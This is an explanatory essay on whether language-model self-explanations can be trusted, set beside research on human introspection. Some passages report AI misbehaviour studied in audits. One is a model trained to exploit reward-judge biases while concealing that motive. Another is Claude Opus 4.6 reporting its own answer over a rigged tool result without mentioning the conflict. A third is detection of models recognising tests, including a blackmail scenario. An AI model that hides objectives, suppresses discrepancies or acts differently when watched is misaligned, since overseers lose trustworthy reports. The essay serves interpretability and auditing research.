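If a report and a choice rely on the same parts of the network, they probably have a common cause. Researchers can test for this overlap without reading the report, so the method would also work on reports in a code or an unfamiliar language. But it does not show that a report describes a particular decision, because the choices and reports came from separate conversations and could share only the stored preference.

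The test also provides little evidence about a single model. The similarity scores had standard deviations of 0.26 for the accurate group and 0.10 for the other. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, a score above 0.28 would be about 26 times as likely from a model in the accurate group as from one in the other group, and a lower score would be about 0.4 times as likely. The second ratio fits the researchers' view that low similarity is not strong evidence against a report. They add that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but not grounded.

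Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences in their study were simple weighted sums of five attributes, and that they studied lightweight adapters instead of fully retrained models. They do not know whether the method would work for complex reports that nobody can verify.

### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model directly to explain itself, provided they have correct explanations to train on. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained these from interventions. For example, they gave a model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether its answer changed and what it changed to, then trained a copy of the model to predict this. In another task, the copy had to predict how removing a hint would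 affect the model's answer to an exam question.

One study compared a trained copy of Qwen3-8B with a Llama model trained on the same task, and with Qwen before this training. The table shows the percentage of Qwen's results that each model predicted exactly.

| Model making the prediction | Activations replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
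| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half of all cases. An untrained model's claim that a hint made no difference is therefore very weak evidence.

In another task, models learned to describe what features respond to. On Llama-3.1-8B's features, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3, but Llama-3-8B, a slightly older relative, scored 77.0. The advantage over Qwen therefore seems to come from similar activations, which a close relative also has. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because they trained only the copy and left the model it explained unchanged.

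*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* uses a simpler source of correct explanations. The researchers blanked out one word of the input at a time and measured its influence on the model's answer:

influence of w = P(answer | text) − P(answer | text with w blanked out)

They then trained the model to name the word with the most influence. On a task of judging whether short posts were positive or negative, they counted an explanation as faithful if removing the named word changed the answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of faithful explanations from 14.0 to 25.5 percent, while training on the correct answers to the task instead left it at 14.1 percent. Even the explanations constructed for training passed only 30.4 percent of the time in a separate check, because many answers do not depend on any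 single word.

After the model learned to name the important word for these posts, it also gave faithful explanations more often on other tasks. The proportion of faithful explanations rose by 7.2 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points for identifying the topic of a news headline. The model also improved at other kinds of explanation, such as editing a text to reverse its own answer, but training on those kinds did not carry over reliably to new tasks.

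### Has the model only learned to pass the test?

A model trained to match a measure may learn to do so without reporting its own processing. The word-blanking study responds to this worry by arguing that the trained model did not follow one fixed rule. For the posts, it often named negations and emotional words such as "hate", while for the news headlines it named words such as "Iraq" and "Stocks". This argument is not very convincing, because a model that had only learned to pick the most telling word for each task would also name different words for posts and headlines.

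Li and colleagues' comparison better addresses whether general knowledge of which hints matter is enough to predict a model's answers. If it were, Llama should have learned to predict Qwen's answers about as well as Qwen did, but Llama was 25 points worse. This result may not extend to other behaviour, since Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage for more varied edits to prompts.

The measure can also be wrong, because Li and colleagues took their reference descriptions from an automated system. They reviewed 100 of the trained model's descriptions that had received the lowest score and judged only about 27 percent to be clear errors. More often, the reference description was wrong. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its reference description was about technical terms. The trained model correctly described the feature as responding to comparisons and contrasts,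 so it had not simply learned to repeat the mistakes in its training material.

The hidden-preference experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers never rewarded accurate reports, so training on the measure used to test the reports could not have made them accurate.

### Validating a report

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose four ways to validate a self-report. One is to intervene on the network. If a model claims that some information drove its answer, changing that information inside the network should change the answer. Another is to compare the report with the results of other methods, such as probes and attribution graphs.

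The third is to check that the report stays the same when the investigator rewords the question or samples again at a low temperature. Reports about similar inputs should also be similar, but only where other methods have shown that the model processed those inputs similarly. The fourth is to check that the model's confidence is calibrated. For example, about 90 percent of the reports it gives with 90 percent confidence should agree with the mechanism.

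These checks are not equally informative. The claim about carrying the 1 would probably pass the third check, because the model would repeat the school method however the researchers phrased the question. It would probably fail the first, because changing the last-digit feature should change the answer even though the explanation mentions no such step.

A model's explanation can help even when investigators have to run interventions anyway, because testing a suggested mechanism is easier than searching for one among millions of features. Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports to generate hypotheses and to decide quickly which cases to examine, but call them "relatively weak evidence" until independent methods confirm them. Investigators could also validate a sample of reports and use the success rate to judge later reports of the same kind, as long as the cases are similar.

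The survey warns against relying on self-reports to show that a model has no hidden objective. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the automated judges used to train language models. The training also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, so its denial would be worthless as evidence. The training led the model, for example, to add an unrequested rhyme about a poem it had just written. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. When they suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48 to 12 percent.

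## Is text generated from a model's activations better evidence?

When a user asks a model to explain itself, the answer depends on the wording of the question and on how developers trained the model to talk about itself. A natural language autoencoder instead translates a single activation vector into a few short passages of English, without asking the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and used it to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

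### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of a model. The first, the model under study, processes text as usual while the researchers record its activation vector h for one token at one layer. The second, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with h inserted where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description. It does not receive the original text. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of h.

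The researchers train the last two copies together to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a closer reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

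This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a snippet of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking" about as it predicts the next words. This initial training alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Later in training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's token probabilities close to those it had after the initial training, so that it continues to write ordinary English.

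The two copies could still share a code hidden in readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a useful check by scoring descriptions with an independent reconstructor, which would not have learned any code the trained pair had developed.

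The verbalizer's only inputs are h and a fixed prompt, so two descriptions can differ only because the activations differ or because of random sampling. The text is therefore causally connected to the model's internal state, which is hard to establish for ordinary self-explanations, but the text may still be wrong.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

In one experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

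To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original's vector from the edited one's. As in concept injection, they then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

At a sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The plan may lie partly in other layers or at other tokens, or the reconstruction may have lost some of it.

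The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

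### A rigged tool

The researchers auditing Opus 4.6 found that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

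The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph shows only where the answer came from, so it does not confirm this part of the account.

### Invented details and recurring themes

The descriptions often contain false details. In the rhyme experiment, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the text supported about 64 percent of claims about its theme, 28 percent of claims about names and other entities, and 24 percent of claims about finer details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention.

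More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that false claims increased when the training was repeated on three open models. Yet the descriptions also became more informative, since another model could use them to make better predictions.

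Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to read for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. This is a form of consistency, and its value depends on whether the errors are independent. As an invented example, suppose a true claim appears in 60 percent of descriptions and a false one in 20 percent. If the errors are independent, a claim that appears in all five of five descriptions is more likely to be true by a ratio of:

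0.6⁵ / 0.2⁵ = 243

If all five descriptions repeat the same error, they count as one and the ratio is only 3. The real ratio is probably in between, because the same verbalizer generates every description and neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text. A verbalizer might also tend to repeat certain guesses, as Qwen did when it kept naming "apple" as the injected concept.

Another audit shows how to check for this. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation with a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious clue. Across five conversations, each with a different answer language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer far more often than other foreign languages, mentions of which stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not mentioning foreign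 languages indiscriminately. The researchers later found a likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much an autoencoder depends on the summaries it starts from. They trained two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. For a text about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the autoencoders' statements were plausible, meaning true of the text.

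| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the other, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. This may be partly because its descriptions usually gave the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal. The false statements may also have followed a pattern. If the verbalizer always described texts about sport as texts about medieval cookery, the reconstructor could learn that medieval cookery meant sport, but a person who took the descriptions literally would always get the topic wrong.

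In another version of the experiment, the researchers ended every starting summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to distinguish activations. The false statements could remain because they varied with the activation.

The ordinary autoencoder in this test also produced mostly false statements, far more than the one for Opus 4.6, so its error rate may not apply to larger models. But the result shows that text can get a high reconstruction score almost regardless of how much of it is true.

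*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the effect of falsifying one claim in a description. A scoring model that used the descriptions to pick the matching activation from 40 candidates succeeded 95.0 percent of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9 percent with the falsified ones. The false claim increased the angle between the reconstructed and true activations by 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Training that rewards good reconstruction therefore barely penalizes the verbalizer for getting that claim wrong.

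### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a problem with the criterion itself. They imagine an activation that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a description that mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news does not improve the reconstruction. Replacing that claim with the false one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. A description can therefore identify an activation correctly and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

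Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstructor's error more than removing a false one, although the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that removing a related false claim also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. They take this to suggest that the score depends on how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. The test covered only claims about the input text, so it doesn't directly show whether claims about the model's reasoning follow the same pattern.

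Defenders of the method can point to evidence beyond the score. Editing "rabbit" or "reward" in a description changed what the model did, and an attribution graph and the training data confirmed two of the audits. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but say the support comes from the interventions and other checks. In their view, the edited words pick out a state that affects the output, but that state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer.

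This is right about the reconstruction score, but it understates how useful the reconstructor is. With it, an investigator can turn almost any sentence about the model into a vector and test its effect, which is much easier than building an attribution graph. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a check of this kind, in which the investigator edits one claim and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim remains unverified. If it does, the investigator steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. A failed steering test would be fairly weak evidence against the claim, since even the rhyme edit worked only half the time.

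Their more serious objection is that independent checks are hardest to find where developers most want to use the method. For example, developers want to detect when a model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions indicated this on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way.

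Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer this measure to asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test. If asked, the model could draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and it might not answer honestly. But when the descriptions don't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the model was unaware of being tested. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own text did. They did not express awareness even at tokens right next to an explicit mention of being tested.

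A description can also be true but add nothing to what the text already reveals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found this for earlier methods on some tasks. Identifying a hidden motive is a harder test because the model has learned to conceal it. In an auditing game, an investigating model tried to identify the motive of the model that exploited known biases in automated judges. With an autoencoder and no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 percent.

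The verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its descriptions of the biases may have come from its own parameters rather than from the activation. But descriptions from autoencoders at a later layer did not mention the general idea of judge bias, even though those autoencoders started with the same knowledge in their parameters. Earlier work had also found no features for that idea at later layers. The descriptions therefore seem to have depended at least partly on what was in the activation.

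One researcher is working on a different reward, which adds credit for names, numbers and quotations that appear in the source text. After 800 training steps on one Qwen model, the share of such details that appeared in the text rose from 12.4 to 41.7 percent, while the fraction of variance explained hardly changed. The work is unfinished, and the check counts only exact matches. The reward could reduce invented details, but it would not detect a false claim about what an activation does.

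### What a model could report but does not

A model's own reports can draw on only part of what its activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) tried to find that part in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation h at position t would change the final layer's activation at that or a later position t′. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

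J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Averaging picks out what the model can generally put into words, rather than what happens to affect one output.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". They then split vectors for whole concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions, which they call the J-space part, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared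 with 5 percent for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

The lens also revealed content that the model did not write. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at successive layers. In another test, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared as the model read suspicious search results. These words are useful leads, but single words don't state a claim. "Fake" could refer to the search results or to something the model is about to write.

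Other information affected the output without entering the J-space. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when they asked what part of speech would come next in the same passage. A correct answer to such a question therefore doesn't show that the model could have reported the information before anyone asked.

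*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers swapped a model's J-space representation of Spanish for the one of French while it read a Spanish passage. When asked, the model named the language as French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Its report depended on a real internal state and would count as grounded in it, but a different part of the computation kept the model writing in Spanish.

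## How reliable are people's explanations of their own behaviour?

People's explanations of their own behaviour can be unreliable too. Psychologists could not directly observe how a person made a decision, so they tested these explanations by changing something that affected people's behaviour and checking whether people named it as a reason. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed many such experiments and reported several new ones.

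In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. They were not sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

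Similarly, Qwen3-8B kept picking the television show at the top of a list and gave the show's success as its reason.

### Why a matching guess matters more than a mistake

Someone who explains a decision wrongly might have made up a plausible reason, or might have some access to the decision but remember it badly. To distinguish these, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with the guesses of observers who had no access to the decision. Their most detailed comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a file about someone applying to be a counsellor.

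The researchers varied five details. The file could describe the applicant as attractive, give her an excellent academic record, mention a serious car accident or report that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Some participants also expected to meet her. All the participants rated her on four qualities, then rated how much each detail had influenced them. The researchers could calculate the actual average effect of each detail by comparing participants who had received different versions. The observers did not read the file and only estimated how such details would affect their judgement.

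| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. For the other three qualities, the participants' reports agreed with the observers' guesses and had little or no relation to the actual effects. Even partial access to their own decisions should have made the participants more accurate than the observers, and poor memory alone should not have produced errors that matched the observers' so closely. One would expect these results if both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what makes a person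 likeable or sympathetic.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard also applies to experts such as stockbrokers, who can describe, at least roughly, how much weight they give to different facts about a company, but may just be remembering what they learned in training. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a stockbroker which weights a colleague would use. If the answer predicts the stockbroker's own judgements as well as the self-report does, the self-report is not evidence of access to the process behind those judgements. Researchers apply the same standard to models when they compare a model's self-explanation with one from an outside explainer.

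The table is less conclusive than it looks because each correlation is based on only five details. A measured correlation of −0.31, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.8. The estimates of agreement with observers are also imprecise, but they were high for all four qualities.

### Group effects and individual reasons

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests and defined causality incorrectly. One problem is that the experiments compared individual reports with group effects. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes.

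Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows why the difference between groups and individuals matters. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide". But if 10 percent would have given the expected answer anyway, the pairs made no difference for about half of those who gave it. These students' explanations may have been correct, but the experiment cannot show which students they were.

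The objection applies less strongly to the stockings experiment. All four pairs were the same, so anyone who said their pair had a finer knit was wrong about the stockings. But that pair may still have seemed finer to them, and they may have chosen it for that reason. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Smith and Miller also argued that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position. The complaint is fair where Nisbett and Wilson attribute accurate reports to a lucky choice of theory. But they also compared participants with observers, and that result would have counted against their position if participants had been clearly more accurate.

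### Switched photographs and divided brains

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

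Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed, the rate was no more than 26 percent. People who had detected one switch became suspicious and were more likely to notice others. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports rates of 8.2 and 20.4 percent after excluding these later trials. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

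Some explanations could only have been about the switched face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked the woman's dark hair. Others described the original choice, as when someone praised a smile although the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Many details, such as a nice nose, could have applied to either face. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. A confident, detailed explanation was therefore almost no evidence that the person had actually made that choice.

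Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation in which people also confabulate when nobody has switched the photograph. The experiment raises this possibility but doesn't establish it. Someone who explains a choice by looking at the photograph in their hand will be right more often when it is the one they chose, because it has the features that attracted them.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. Vogel's Lund University thesis offers better evidence, because its participants still missed false feedback about their choices after being told to look for it. The effect also extends beyond faces. When Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched samples of jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more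 than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The participants in these experiments might have had access to the real reason and failed to use it. Split-brain patients provide a clearer case because their anatomy limits what information can reach the part of the brain that controls speech. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what appears on the right side of the visual field. The right half controls the left hand and receives what appears on the left.

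The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. But when they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

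Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter. The case shows that a person can explain an action fluently, and apparently sincerely, without access to its cause, but it doesn't show how often this happens in people whose brain halves are connected.

### What people are asked, and when

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that the reliability of a report depends on how the person produces it. When people think aloud while solving a problem, they put into words what is already in their short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon say that thinking aloud does not change people's thinking unless the instructions make them report something they would not otherwise have paid attention to. If a psychologist asks people about something they never paid attention to, they have to infer the answer and may get it wrong.

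A shopper who says "now I'm comparing the third pair with the fourth" is reporting what they are attending to. To explain why they preferred the fourth pair, they have to identify a cause they may never have noticed. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, similarly contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thoughts. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment confuse the causes of a decision with the decision process, and introspection with looking back on a past event. This is a good defence of introspection, but it does not make people's explanations of why they chose something any more reliable.

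*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people gave more information about the steps of a decision when they thought aloud during it than when they reported on it afterwards. But in a test with four tasks, thinking aloud altered people's accuracy on simple addition and on choices between two gambles. Reports collected afterwards contained a lot of forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks.

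Even a report made at the right time may give only the results of mental processes. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be a useless hint. Everyone in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Someone thinking aloud might have reported the pendulum idea as soon as it came to them and still not have known where it came from.

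### Can better questions help?

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with switched photographs on 30 people, but interviewed each of them at length about one of the switched choices. The photograph lay face down during the interview. The interviewer asked participants to think back to the moment when they first saw the two faces and describe what they did next. The interviewer asked how they had chosen, never why, and brought them back to that moment when they began to generalise or justify themselves.

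Participants detected 20 of 25 switches after these interviews (80 percent), compared with 16 of 48 without them (33 percent). These totals include people who said they had noticed something only when the experimenter asked or revealed the trick. The interviews also increased immediate detection, which was 32 percent with them and 10 percent without.

The interviewer had also performed the card trick and knew which photographs were switched. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this did not affect the results, because the transcripts contain no hints about the faces. A more serious problem is that the interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, and the interviewer repeatedly encouraged participants to picture the original faces. This alone could have helped them recognise that the photograph was wrong.

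The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can recall what they chose than that they can find out why. In the interviews, participants described steps such as imagining how a woman would react if they said hello. These reports may well be accurate, but the fact that participants detected the switch does not confirm them.

### Do people know how things seem to them?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to use such reports without first deciding whether they are true. He called it heterophenomenology, roughly the study of another person's experience from the outside. The investigator records what people say, works out what they believe about their experience, and then tries to explain those beliefs. Dennett compares this to reading fiction, where the novelist has authority over events in the novel but not in the world. Similarly, a shopper has authority over whether the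 stockings on the right seemed finer, but not over what made them seem so or what caused the choice.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people have even this much authority. Many people believe they see a wide area clearly until they try to identify a playing card at the edge of their vision. In surveys from the 1950s, most Americans said they dreamed mainly in black and white, but in later surveys most people reported colour. He thinks it more likely that people's opinions about their dreams followed changes in film and television than that the dreams themselves changed.

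Dennett could reply that the surveys still show what people believed about their dreams, and that these beliefs need explaining whether or not they are true. This defends the method, but a report of how something seems is then direct evidence only of what the person believes, and an investigator would need other evidence to learn about the experience.

### From people to language models

Because models learned to explain themselves largely from human explanations, they can give plausible reasons without access to the real cause, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it claimed to have carried the one in an addition problem. Research on humans helps investigators recognise such explanations, and shows that they should not treat confidence or detail as a sign of access to the cause. Singh and colleagues also draw on this research to warn that people who seem to be introspecting on their memory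 may be relying on superficial cues such as familiarity.

But studies of people cannot show how often models confabulate. A model may make the same mistake as a person because it learned from human explanations, not because it has the same limits on introspection.

Researchers can also test models in ways that are impossible with people. They could ask Qwen3-8B to choose from its list of shows again with no memory of its first choice, which nobody could do with a shopper. This largely answers the objection about groups and individuals, because the effect is measured for one model and one prompt. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also intervene on its activations.

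Other comparisons with people are less exact. Replacing a model's answer with one it rejected resembles the experiment with switched photographs. But a person may still remember the original face, whereas the model computes new activations for the replacement answer and keeps none from the original one. It could still detect that the replacement does not fit its processing of the question. The split-brain patient is most like a model explaining an answer pasted into a new conversation, since neither has access to the original cause. Within a single conversation, a model's stored keys and values remain available and do not fade as human memories do.

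A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, but the reasons for trusting what people say when they think aloud do not automatically apply to it. Ericsson and Simon assume that people would think in much the same way if they kept silent. That assumption fails for a model that needs its written reasoning to reach the answer.

Dennett's heterophenomenology applies only partly to models. Investigators can record a model's reports about its states and try to explain why it produced them, without assuming that they are true. But the method also treats a person's words as expressing beliefs about how things seem to them, and a model's fluent use of human language does not settle whether it has such beliefs.

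## How should contradictory or baffling statements be interpreted?

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment were wrong about why they had chosen a pair of stockings, but the researchers easily understood their explanations. When a statement seems contradictory or absurd, an investigator first has to find out what the speaker means. Anthropologists often face this problem, and philosophers have argued for decades about one example from the 1930s.

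The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months with the Azande, who live in central Africa between the Nile and the Uele. His 1937 book *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* describes their belief that witches have a substance in their bodies that can harm other people. A man passes it to all his sons and a woman to all her daughters. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the argument that seems to follow:

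1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
3. A clan is a group of people related biologically through the male line.
4. One man in the clan is a witch.
5. Therefore every man in the clan is a witch.

The argument also needs the unstated premise that a man can get the substance only from his father. Evans-Pritchard wrote, "Azande see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". In practice, they regarded only a witch's close relatives on his father's side as witches.

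The Azande had several ways to avoid the conclusion. A proven witch's relatives might claim that he was a bastard and so not a member of their clan, a defence that relies on the unstated premise. A man could also have witchcraft substance that stayed "cool" all his life and never hurt anyone. An autopsy that found no substance in a man's body cleared his close relatives, but the Azande did not conclude that it cleared the whole clan.

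### What the belief was for

Evans-Pritchard explained the missing conclusion by looking at when people used the belief. In an earlier paper, *Witchcraft* (1935), he reports that people asked an oracle whether a certain man's witchcraft was making someone ill at that moment, never whether he was a witch. In the most important oracle, they gave poison to a chicken and took the result as the answer. Knowing that every man in a clan was a witch would not have helped with this, because the patient would still not know which of them was causing the illness.

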